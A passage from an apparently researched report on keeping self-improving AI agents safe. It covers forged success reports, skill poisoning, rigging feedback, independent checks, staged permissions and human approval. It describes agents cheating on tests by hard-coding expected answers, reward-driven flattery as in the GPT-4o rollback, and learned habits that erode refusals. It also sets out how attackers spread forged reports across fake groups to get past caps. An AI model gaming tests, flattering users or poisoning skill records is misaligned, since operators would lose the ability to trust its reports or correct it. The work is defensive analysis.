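Here *v* is the share of starting weight given to fake identities, and *α* is the share of the score that comes from calls between agents. With *α* at 0.85, a common setting for PageRank, and fakes holding 10% of the starting weight, the limit is 0.865. This offers little protection, since attackers could get up to 86.5% of the usage score without exceeding the limit.

In a simulation, a group of fake agents called each other repeatedly. They received 11–12% of the total rank when the ranking combined call counts with performance, 14–17% when it used only call counts, and 8–9% when it used only performance. But the fake agents did not lie about outcomes, and the proof for the combined ranking assumes that collusion leaves the performance score unchanged, which is the score that feedback poisoning attacks.

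If every agent gets the same starting weight, AgentRank-UC is also symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's result applies to it. Each new fake identity gets its own starting weight. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving more weight to verified agents. This would help because it gives the public ranking a trusted starting point, which it otherwise lacks.

### Requiring support from separate groups

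For skills, Chen and colleagues piloted a rule they call a provenance-diversity gate. Before SkillClaw can add a behaviour to a skill, the evidence for it must come from at least three users in three separate clusters of accounts. The gate also rejects a behaviour if one source supplies most of the evidence, and penalises records with very similar wording.

The gate blocked all 25 poisoned updates in which the attacker's three records came from one cluster. Without the gate, all 25 entered the skill. The gate also accepted the one genuine update tested, which had support from five varied sessions.

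These results are less informative than they look. Chen and colleagues supplied the gate with the groups of accounts that belonged together, so a rule requiring three clusters was bound to reject evidence from one. With only one genuine update, the test gives almost no information about how often the gate would block useful lessons. The gate would reject even a correct step if only one team had discovered it.

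Chen and colleagues warn that coordinated Sybil identities may imitate diversity. The attacker would need three accounts with no visible connection, each submitting one record. The original attack also used three records and already varied their wording, so the gate makes the attack harder only if unconnected accounts are hard to get.

### The backup skill with a cap

A cap on each group has the same weakness when it applies to a success count. Without a cap, 54 forged successes lift the backup skill's lower bound to the promotion threshold of 0.80. If the operator recognises that these reports share a source and counts them as one, the honest record of 12 successes in 20 becomes 13 in 21 and the bound is only 0.41. The operator can do this without deciding whether the reports are false.

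The attacker can respond by spreading the reports across groups that look unrelated. The table assumes that each of these groups counts as one report and that the 20 honest reports all come from separate sources.

| Groups the forged reports appear to come from | Record after the cap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 of 21 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 22 of 30 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 32 of 40 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 42 of 50 | 0.71 |
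| 54 | 66 of 74 | 0.80 |

With 54 apparent groups the cap has no effect.

The cap also slows honest promotion, because real users come in groups too. Even a skill that never fails needs successes from 16 separate groups before its bound reaches 0.80, so a company with five teams could never promote a skill. A skill that works 90% of the time needs about 62 groups. Raising the cap helps honest users and the attacker about equally. If each group could count for up to five reports, that skill would need 13 groups instead of 62, and the attacker would need 11 fake groups instead of 54.

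The operator can do better by making groups expensive to fake. A rating on the ERC-8004 registry on Ethereum costs about 5.5 cents in fees, so 54 ratings from separate wallets would cost about $3. If each group had to be a customer with its own $100 monthly contract, the attack would cost at least $5,400. That would deter a developer who is tired of approving deletions, but perhaps not someone who plans to extort a company once its backups are gone.

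## What makes a check on outcomes independent enough to trust?

To establish whether a skill worked, the operator needs an *independent check*, because an influence cap doesn't show this. An independent check is a test of the outcome, and the test's errors are largely unrelated to those of the agent and its raters. Restoring data from the remaining backups is a good check on the backup skill, because the 54 forged successes don't affect whether the data comes back.

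Most outcomes are hard to test, so developers often settle for a second model's opinion or tests that the agent wrote itself. Both can miss the same errors the agent misses.

### Two requirements

Asadolahi and colleagues set out what a check needs before it can correct self-graded memories. Let *U* be 1 if a memory is right and 0 if it is wrong, *r* the agent's own grade and *V* the check's grade. The two graders' errors are

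b = r − U and ν = V − U

The check must track the truth, so the correlation between *V* and *U* should be high. Its errors must also be independent of the agent's, so the correlation between *ν* and *b* should be close to zero. Asadolahi and colleagues call these two conditions the *Error-Independence Assumption*. A stronger model can track the truth better than the agent does and still approve many of the same wrong answers.

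To see why shared errors matter, suppose the operator moves each stored score a fraction *α* of the way towards the check's grade. The error that remains is

b′ = (1 − α)b + αν

Now split the check's error into a part that follows the agent's error and a part that doesn't, ν = βb + η. Substituting gives

b′ = (1 − α(1 − β))b + αη

If *β* is 1, the first term equals *b* whatever the operator chooses for *α*. The check repeats every one of the agent's mistakes, and the correction only adds noise of its own. If *β* is 0, the agent's error shrinks by the full fraction *α*. With the best choice of *α*, the variance of the error falls by

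(1 − β)²Var(b)² / ((1 − β)²Var(b) + Var(η))

If *η* varies as much as *b*, the reduction is 50% when *β* is 0, 20% when it is 0.5 and 1% when it is 0.9. By this algebra, a check can help when *β* is below 1 but not when it is 1 or more, so a partly biased check can still be useful if it is otherwise accurate.

### Why one rule for every score isn't enough

Marking down all the scores from an agent that grades generously won't separate a right memory from a wrong one if both have a score of 1. Any rule that uses only the old score will give them the same new score. If the rule also preserves the order of the scores, an agent that retrieves the highest-scoring memories will retrieve the same ones as before.

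Asadolahi and colleagues confirmed this on a bank of 50 factual memories. Five common ways of rescaling the scores left the ranking unchanged. Even rules fitted to the correct answers raised the rank correlation between score and truth only from −0.08 to 0.08 for one rule and 0.10 for the other.

Rescaling can work for a skill's overall success rate, where the operator needs only the average. If the grader's leniency is *ℓ* and its sensitivity is *s*, then

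true rate = (recorded rate − ℓ) / (s − ℓ)

For the backup skill with the more lenient grader, this gives (0.844 − 0.76) / (0.90 − 0.76), or 0.60, which is correct. But dividing by 0.14 magnifies any error in the recorded rate about sevenfold. The operator also has to estimate *ℓ* and *s* from outcomes that an independent check has already graded, and assume they are the same for this skill.

### Seven checks on one memory bank

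Asadolahi and colleagues compared several checks on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had produced and graded. Each check could lower a memory's score but not raise it. The scores' correlation with the truth started at 0.22, and a perfect check would have raised it by 0.75.

| Check | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the agent's | Change in score accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
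| Grading against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Self-consistency (asking the same model again) | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Mean vote of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |

Only the check that looked up evidence was informative about the truth and made errors independent of the agent's. Self-consistency also made independent errors, but it provided little information about the truth. The larger GPT models tracked the truth somewhat better than the smallest one, but their errors also followed the agent's more closely.

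Combining the three GPT models didn't solve the problem. When all three approved an answer, it was right only 21% of the time. Asadolahi and colleagues used the correct answers to find the best weighting of the models' votes, but even that weighted vote correlated with the truth at only 0.42.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers an explanation for why panels add so little. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

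k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here *φ* was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone.

Some of those sentences are ambiguous, so part of the "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people didn't share. But the result was almost the same when the task was to choose the better of two answers, with nine judges giving only as much information as 2.0 independent ones.

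Shared bias probably explains only part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and retrieved evidence. If each check's errors had varied as much as the agent's, then by the formula above GPT-5.4 could remove about a third of the error variance and retrieved evidence just under half. The difference in the table is much larger, which suggests that retrieved evidence did better mainly because it was right more often.

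The bank was also unusual because the agent had marked 144 of its 300 answers as correct, but only 15 of those 144 were. A few right answers therefore had a large effect on the correlations. For questions like these, finding evidence is also close to finding the answer, whereas an agent that reorganises a company's files can't look up whether it did so correctly. The comparison is good evidence that new information helps more than another model's opinion on obscure facts, but not that a model can't usefully inspect a log or a piece of code.

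### Correcting a working agent

The correction that raised accuracy on the BIRD database questions from 54.0% to 56.9%, compared with 52.4% without memory, is called LUCID. It marks a memory as untrusted if its query

- crashed, ran out of time or gave different results on two runs,
- returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or
- searched for a name that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another memory.

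LUCID makes no extra model calls and has no access to the correct query. It raised the benefit of having a memory from 1.6 percentage points to 4.5. The gain was 1.9 points in one ordering of the questions and 3.9 in the other. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, although the first, 0.2 to 3.6, only barely did.

This experiment supports LUCID more directly than it supports the error-independence condition. Asadolahi and colleagues measured the correlations on the factual bank, not on BIRD. For BIRD, they argue that LUCID's errors are independent by design because it examines how a query behaves instead of asking a model. That is plausible for queries that crash, but a query that runs and returns a believable wrong number would get past both LUCID and the agent.

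Results from one memory bank and one benchmark reasonably support the claim that outside evidence can repair self-graded memory when second opinions can't, but they don't show how much it would help with other kinds of work. Neither test included an attacker, who might fake the evidence as well as the feedback.

### How precise must a detector be?

LUCID misses many wrong memories, but that does no new harm, since those memories simply stay as they were. Harm comes from demoting good ones. Let *ρ* be the detector's *precision*, the share of flagged memories that are really wrong. If demoting a wrong memory gains *g* on average and demoting a good one loses *h*, the expected effect of a flag is

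ρg − (1 − ρ)h

This is positive when

ρ > h / (g + h)

LUCID's precision was 0.90 across 649 flags, so out of 100 flagged memories, 90 would be wrong and 10 would be good. If *g* and *h* are both one hour of work, the threshold is 0.50 and demoting all 100 saves a net 80 hours. But if each good memory holds a repair procedure that saves nine hours, while each wrong one wastes only one, the threshold is 9 / (1 + 9), or 0.90, and the 90 hours gained cancel the 90 hours lost. Asadolahi and colleagues compare LUCID with a threshold of 0.50, which assumes that demoting a good memory does as much harm as demoting a wrong one does good.

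As with fake accounts, precision falls when wrong memories are rare. On BIRD, about 46% of memories were wrong. If 10% had been wrong, a detector with the same rates of correct and false alarms would have had a precision of about 0.54. At 5%, its precision would have been about 0.36, and demoting the flagged memories would have done more harm than good. An operator should measure precision again after the agent improves, because wrong memories will then be rarer.

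### Tests that stay with a skill

A promotion gate can stop a bad rewrite of a skill from entering the store, whereas demotion deals with bad memories that are already there. The usual gate reruns the task that prompted the rewrite, which doesn't show whether the new version has broken something else.

Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, give each skill a set of tests that stays in force when the skill changes. A model writes eight tests from up to 64 of the skill's past runs. Some tests check the result, some check the steps taken, and some forbid a mistake that caused an earlier failure. Every proposed rewrite then has to face the same tests:

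1. If it passes all of them, it replaces the current version.
2. If more than half of the eight tests fail and are labelled critical, the system rejects it at once.
3. Otherwise the agent gets up to three chances to repair it, without any change to the tests.
4. If it still fails, the old version stays.

In one example, an agent improves how a skill ranks search results but drops the step that removes duplicates. The answers look the same on most inputs, so tests of the answers pass. A test of the skill's steps catches the omission, and the agent restores the step while keeping the better ranking.

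Yi and colleagues added these tests to four skill-learning systems on three benchmarks. They measured *retained accuracy*, which is performance on old kinds of task after the agent has learned from new ones, and *adaptation accuracy*, which is performance on the new ones. Across all twelve combinations of system and benchmark, retained accuracy rose by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points and adaptation accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.5 points. With the EvoSkill system on Lifelong AgentBench, for example, retained accuracy rose from 48.2% to 59.1% and adaptation accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

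When the tests stayed fixed during repair, 9% of the versions accepted after a repair made the agent worse at old tasks. This rose to 24% when the system wrote new tests with the repaired version in view, because a faulty rewrite could then influence its own test. Using different models as agent and test writer helped too. Yi and colleagues tried every pairing of five models in these roles, and the results were weakest when one model did both jobs.

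The tests protect only the tasks they cover. After an accepted rewrite, the agent got worse at 4% of the old tasks that the tests covered and 18% of those they didn't. New skills have no history to test against, so they enter the library unchecked. The method was also much worse at judging changes that involved irreversible actions, which is a serious weakness if a skill deletes backups. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61 for those changes, compared with 0.90 in the main audit.

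Lasting tests can also preserve a false record. Yi and colleagues stored faulty outputs from 60 skills as if someone had verified them, and the resulting tests blocked 31% of correct fixes. Retiring a test when it contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8%, but a deployed agent seldom has such an answer. An attacker who poisons the history before the system writes its tests could therefore cause the gate to block fixes to the planted behaviour.

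### Tests the agent can influence

A test stops being independent if the agent can change it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often agents cheat by giving them programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so they can pass only by violating the instructions. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered performance on the ordinary version of the tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance, but they could still cheat by writing code that recognised a test's inputs and returned the expected answers.

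Tests that an agent writes for itself can be unreliable even when the agent isn't cheating. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents improved their strategies and their tests together over several rounds. Weaker agents often found a useful strategy and then spoiled it, while continuing to pass their own easy tests. Stronger agents were more stable but could still misjudge how they would perform when conditions changed. Requiring the tests to get steadily harder didn't reliably help. The paper concludes that an agent needs an outside signal that it can't write, see or directly optimise for.

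Basing tests on outside documents may not be enough to make them trustworthy. In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a separate model session wrote tests from documentation and other public sources, without access to the benchmark's own tests. In a sample of 15 tasks, the model-written tests covered 88.9% of what the human-written tests were meant to check, but they did not separate successes from failures well. Of 84 results, 49% earned credit on the benchmark's tests, and the share was only 57% among those that passed the model-written tests. The model-written tests also passed 58% of the results that earned no credit.

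Letting an agent revise its skills more times against tests it built itself can make it worse. On a set of social reasoning problems, Yan and colleagues' agent scored 82.7% when allowed up to three revisions, 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten. They attribute the decline to skills that fit the tests too closely.

An operator can make tests harder to game by holding some of them back. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) supplements the tests an agent can see with *metamorphic checks*, which change a task in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answer. For example, a program that adds up invoices should give the same total whatever order they are in. These checks need no answer key. The paper then uses a separate set of hidden tests to find skills that work on their own kind of task but cause failures when the agent uses them elsewhere.

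### Outcomes that arrive late

The most trustworthy verdict may come long after the agent has finished. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives examples such as a customer confirming that a problem is solved, a later process succeeding, and a person approving the work. If the company tries a restore every 30 days, the backup skill will have collected about 60 reports before the first restore.

Research on code written by agents shows why the delay matters. When a project accepts an agent's code, it in effect records a success. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Xia and Miller followed such code in 182 projects and found that it lasted about as long as code written by people but needed more bug fixes afterwards. A record made on the day of acceptance would miss those fixes.

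The length of the follow-up also matters. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes a study that followed code for no more than three weeks after it was accepted, while *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 accepted changes for 90 days. An operator who compares a skill's new version with its old one should follow both for the same length of time. Otherwise the new version will look better simply because its faults have had less time to appear.

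An agent can use a lesson before fully trusting it, so learning doesn't have to slow down while the agent waits for the final verdict. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) describes a system that does this. The episode that produced a lesson can't count as evidence for it, and each later episode counts at most once, however many steps it contained. The system is still biased towards approving lessons, because when feedback arrives only at the end of an episode, a success counts in the lesson's favour, but a failure counts against it only if the agent also got stuck in a loop.

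### Running the task without the skill

Even an accurate report of success doesn't show that the skill caused it. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) ran 240 logic and medical calculation problems twice, once with a relevant skill and once without.

| | Right without the skill | Wrong without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the skill** | 204 | 23 |
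| **Wrong with the skill** | 7 | 6 |

The agent succeeded in 227 of 240 runs with the skills, so an ordinary success record would give the skills a score of 0.946. But the agent also solved 204 of those 227 problems without them. Guo and colleagues therefore use a paired score, which is 1 when only the run with the skill succeeds, 0 when only the run without it succeeds, and ½ when the results match. The average was 0.533, where 0.5 means no net benefit.

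They then used each kind of record to decide when the agent should load a skill on 160 new problems. The agent loaded a skill on 99.4% of the problems with the ordinary record and 26.3% with the paired record. It solved 91.3% either way, so most of the extra loading used compute without solving more problems. The agent was already good at these problems, and skills may matter more on harder ones. But *Skill or Skip?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 513 paired runs on other benchmarks, where skills improved the result in 13.5% of cases, harmed it in 8.4% and made no clear difference in the rest.

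Comparing runs with and without a skill can prevent some false credit if the comparison is designed carefully. *SkillTester* (2026) gives a skill no credit unless the agent used it. *Co-Evolving Skill Generation and Policy Optimization* (2026) promotes a skill only if the model does better with it than without it, but makes that comparison on the same tasks it used to derive the skill. The evidence is therefore partly circular, and a skill that fits only those tasks could pass. Testing the skill on new tasks avoids this.

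A comparison also removes some of a lenient grader's bias, because the grader inflates both runs. If leniency is the same with and without the skill, the recorded difference is

(s − ℓ) × true difference

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a leniency of 0.41, a true gain of 20 percentage points is measured as about 10 points. If the leniency is 0.76, the same gain is measured as about 3 points, so the operator needs many more runs to distinguish it from chance.

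The bias returns if the skill makes wrong answers more convincing. Suppose a skill leaves the agent's error rate at 40% but makes the agent write confident reports, which raise the grader's leniency from 0.41 to 0.61. The skill then appears to raise the success rate by 0.40 × 0.20, or 8 percentage points, although the agent succeeds no more often. To avoid this, the operator has to check the outcomes of both runs without relying on the agent's reports.

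## Can an accurate success record still hide a dangerous habit?

Even if independent checks confirm every reported outcome, a success record shows only how often a skill completes its task. The backup skill could free disk space in each of 100 runs and destroy the last good copy of some data in one of them. Its record would still be perfect, without any false reports. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), says a locally successful update has "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse".

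### Bad habits from real successes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that leads an agent into unintended harmful behaviour. In one experiment, they simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. One model played the customer, the agent chose an action such as explaining a policy or giving a refund, and another model rated the reply. The agent stored each rating and saw its past successes before answering the next customer.

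The agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its share of unsafe answers on ten test requests suddenly rose. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had refunded a customer whose request was unreasonable and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. In another example from the study, a customer who asked only about the exchange policy got a refund. The ratings were genuine, but they did not reflect the company's interest in not giving money away.

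This was a single simulated run, and its feedback may have rewarded bad conduct more reliably than real customers would. The instructions that Shao and colleagues published for the rating model come from a sales scene and give a high score only to an agent that lies about the product. They may have used similar instructions for the service agent.

Shao and colleagues also ran a more controlled test of 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model a hand-written history in which a poor action had earned good ratings, followed by a new request. In one run, GPT-5 made a bad decision in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39. The other five models fell in between. Without the history, none of the seven models made a bad decision. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing, because reassurance had earned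 good ratings before. The researchers wrote the histories to mislead, so the results measure how strongly a one-sided record can sway a model, not how often such records arise.

A coding agent in the same study attempted a set of real software problems three times, drawing strategies from its attempts. On a sample of 50 problems, its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. But the share of requests for malicious code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share in which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A success record would show only the rise in problems solved. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9% and left its success rate at 60%. This instruction is easy to add, but it recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

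Tools that an agent writes can have the same problem. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which the second task was similar to the first but involved a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks an archive, use it successfully on an ordinary file, and then use it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The first success is real, but it isn't evidence that the tool is safe to use on hostile files. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases.

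### Accurate marks and declining trustworthiness

Customer ratings are easy to earn in bad ways. *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether counting correct answers is safer, using ordinary tasks in science, maths, coding and tool use. After each task, the agent learned only whether its answer was correct, and this feedback was always accurate. The researchers then froze the agent's memory and measured its *trustworthiness*, the share of separate test cases in which it met the applicable standards for safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness.

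The table shows the results for the memory method ReasoningBank.

| Type of task | Qwen3-32B, before and after | GPT-5.2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 80.2% → 79.9% | 81.3% → 79.8% |
| Maths | 55.0% → 50.7% | 69.0% → 67.3% |
| Tool use | 77.5% → 76.2% | 75.8% → 58.1% |
| Code | 46.2% → 39.5% | 84.6% → 84.4% |

Trustworthiness fell in all eight comparisons, but changes of a point or two could easily be chance, since the test sets contained only 298 to 946 cases. Another memory method, DC, became more trustworthy as it learned science. Qwen3-32B in maths is the clearest example of higher accuracy hiding a loss of trustworthiness. ReasoningBank raised its accuracy on problems from the AIME competition from 35.3% to 78.0%, while its trustworthiness fell. GPT-5.2's large drop in trustworthiness on tool-use tasks is a different case, because memory also made it slightly less accurate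 at those tasks.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models store lessons from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them with harmful requests. All seven complied more often than before on each of three benchmarks. On browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. In a second version of the experiment, lessons raised GPT-4o's rate to 51%, while ordinary instructions of the same length left it at 38%, so longer prompts don't explain the increase.

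Zhao and colleagues argue that completed tasks teach an agent how to carry on but rarely when to stop. Success counts have the same bias. If the backup skill stops before deleting the last good copy, it doesn't free the disk space, and the run counts as a failure.

An attacker can give an agent a dangerous habit without filing a false report. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang and colleagues showed that an agent can turn verified successes into a skill that does harm outside the situations where it succeeded. *OEP* (2026) found that experiences that are correct in one setting can become general rules that cause failures elsewhere.

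### A flattering update to ChatGPT

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and in its early assessment OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, readers can't tell from its account how much the votes contributed.

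The checks before release had a similar weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user signals, finished the rollout on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Nobody had faked any votes, and a larger sample of honest votes would probably have led to the same mistake.

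### How many clean runs rule out a rare disaster?

Flattery shows up within days because it affects many conversations. Rare damage can stay hidden much longer. If each run has an independent chance *h* of doing serious damage, the probability of *n* runs without any is

(1 − h)^n

If the backup skill does serious damage once in 100 uses, the chance that it gets through 50 runs without damage is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Even a skill this dangerous is therefore more likely than not to have a clean record after 50 runs.

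To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the operator needs enough clean runs that a skill with a 1% rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing them. Solving 0.99^n = 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so the operator needs 299 clean runs. As a shortcut, the highest plausible rate after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/n.

| Clean runs | Highest harm rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Time at two runs a day |
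|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 10 days |
| 50 | 5.8% | 25 days |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5 months |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 4 years |

If one of the runs does damage, the operator needs 473 runs in total to support the same 1% limit.

Even a rate of 1% may be far too high. Suppose, as before, that approving a day's deletions takes an hour and a lost backup takes 200 hours to repair. At two runs a day, approval takes half an hour per run. If the person approving would catch every dangerous deletion, letting the skill run unattended saves time only if the skill does damage less than once in 400 runs. Showing that would take about 1,200 clean runs, or 20 months.

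A run counts as clean only after a trial restore shows that it did no damage. The calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, so the count of clean runs has to restart when a skill is rewritten.

Staging the dangerous situation exposes the habit much faster than ordinary use does. Suppose the oldest backup is the only good copy in one run out of 50, and the skill deletes it half the time. Ordinary use would reveal damage in about one run out of 100. On a test system where the oldest backup is always the only good copy, five runs would have a 97% chance of revealing the problem. The operator can keep these cases as regression tests and repeat them after every rewrite. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, so a long record of ordinary use is still useful evidence.

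### A separate record of harm

A *hazard record* keeps evidence about the harm a behaviour causes separate from evidence that it completes tasks. If the operator combines the two, successes can outweigh a disaster. For example, a skill that runs well 99 times and loses a backup once still has an average score of 0.99. For each skill, the hazard record would list what the skill can damage, whether anyone can undo that damage, any confirmed damage or near misses, and which dangerous situations the operator has tested.

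Some designs separate the two kinds of knowledge. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes an agent for physical tasks with one store for hazards and another for ways to deal with them. The hazard store also holds rules for when to verify that a hazard is gone. TAME gives each memory a usefulness score and a separate note about its risks. In a test with GPT-5.2, removing the notes lowered trustworthiness from 80.9% to 80.2% after the first set of science tasks and made no difference after the second. Written warnings alone may add little, perhaps because the agent still decides whether to follow them.

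Permissions are stronger because software outside the agent can enforce them. In *ETA* (2026), a design for robots, the model can propose changes to its skills but can't rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules. Only the software that runs the agent can promote a change, after testing it. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that whatever proposes an update not be the only evaluator of that update, and that tests cover both hazardous and harmless tasks.

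The backup skill could gain permissions in three stages:

1. The skill lists the backups it would delete, and a person deletes them.
2. The skill moves backups to a holding area on another disk, where they stay recoverable for 60 days. A person approves each permanent deletion.
3. The skill deletes backups unattended, but only if a newer copy of the same data has passed a trial restore.

The agent can use the success record to choose between skills with the same permissions. Moving a skill to the next stage requires staged tests, trial restores and a named person's approval, so neither 54 forged successes nor 1,000 genuine ones would be enough. A skill that is confirmed to have caused damage returns to the first stage. The operator can also introduce each stage with one team, so that an early accident affects only that team's data.

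The holding area requires extra storage, but it probably adds the most safety because it makes an irreversible action reversible. Sixty days covers two monthly trial restores, which gives the operator time to discover a mistake.

### Undoing what an agent has learned

When a skill turns out to be harmful, restoring its previous version doesn't remove copies the agent has made of the flawed step. The operator also has to use provenance records to find everything derived from the bad version, withdraw or re-examine it, and recalculate the affected scores.

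*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that an old skill may fail when restored alongside a newer model or memory format, and recommends restoring a compatible set of versions. If the harmful lesson is in the model's weights, the operator has to return to an earlier version of the model and lose everything useful learned since then.

A rollback changes the agent's future behaviour but can't restore deleted data or repair a robot's broken gripper, so irreversible actions need human approval even with a good rollback system. Shao and colleagues include both safeguards in their deployment checklist and advise testing the rollback before anyone needs it.

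### What strict gates cost

The usual objection to these controls is that they slow useful learning. Tests of promotion gates suggest that the slowdown depends heavily on how well the gate separates good lessons from bad ones.

The gate in *When Should Agents Remember?* tests each proposed lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 counterexamples designed to break it, and 16 tasks the agent can already solve. The gate then accepts the lesson, narrows when it applies, or rejects it. In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 proposals. The 101 rejected proposals that had looked useful failed 22.8% of their counterexamples on average, compared with 1.3% for accepted lessons.

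| Version | Success on WebArena web tasks | Accepted lessons that proved harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| No counterexamples | 37.4% | 10.6% |
| A language model judges instead of automatic checks | 36.7% | 9.4% |
| Lessons rejected without any attempt to narrow them | 37.1% | 4.4% |

The full gate was safer and more useful than the weaker versions, so caution did not reduce performance here. But rejecting flawed lessons outright, instead of narrowing them, lowered it by 2.7 percentage points, and a more conservative gate lost much of the benefit of learning. The gate also needs many extra runs for each proposal.

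These results don't show that the gate prevents disasters, because a lesson counted as harmful if it made the agent worse at other tasks, which is much more common than destroying data. The gate is meant to accept only lessons that fail at most 5% of counterexamples, but even passing 16 out of 16 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%. The paper also proves a guarantee for a stricter gate, but that gate would need more than 150 counterexamples per lesson at 95% confidence.

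Small tests can also reject good changes by chance. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a gate rejected two of three memory updates because they appeared to lower performance by 10.4 and 6.2 points. On separate tasks, all three updated versions scored 14.5 to 18.0 points above the original memory. The apparent losses were no larger than the variation between repeated tests of an unchanged version.

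A general safety filter can harm an agent's performance more than a gate on individual lessons. Cheng and colleagues added such a filter to ReasoningBank with Qwen3-32B. On code, trustworthiness rose from 39.5% to 76.9% and accuracy fell by only one or two points. In tool use, however, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 52.2% and trustworthiness from 76.2% to 66.8%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals limited the rise in harmful behaviour but made agents less successful at harmless tasks. Noor and Jiang found a similar problem in SED, where a rule learned from real harm also blocked legitimate requests.

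It makes sense to keep the strictest gates for skills that can do lasting damage. A bad lesson about formatting spreadsheets leads to a few retries, which would take far less time than waiting for 299 clean runs.

### Approval by habit

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who face constant requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

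Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and the comparison doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands.

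If these rates applied to the backup skill, a typical reviewer would reduce serious damage only from once in 100 runs to once in 116. The automated check would reduce it to about once in 900. Using both would be little better than using the check alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

People may review more carefully when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may be because plans need changes more often. Still, an operator could replace 14 deletion requests a week with one list that shows when each backup's replacement last passed a trial restore. An automated check can handle routine actions, leaving people to review the few that nobody can undo. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes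 changes to production systems.
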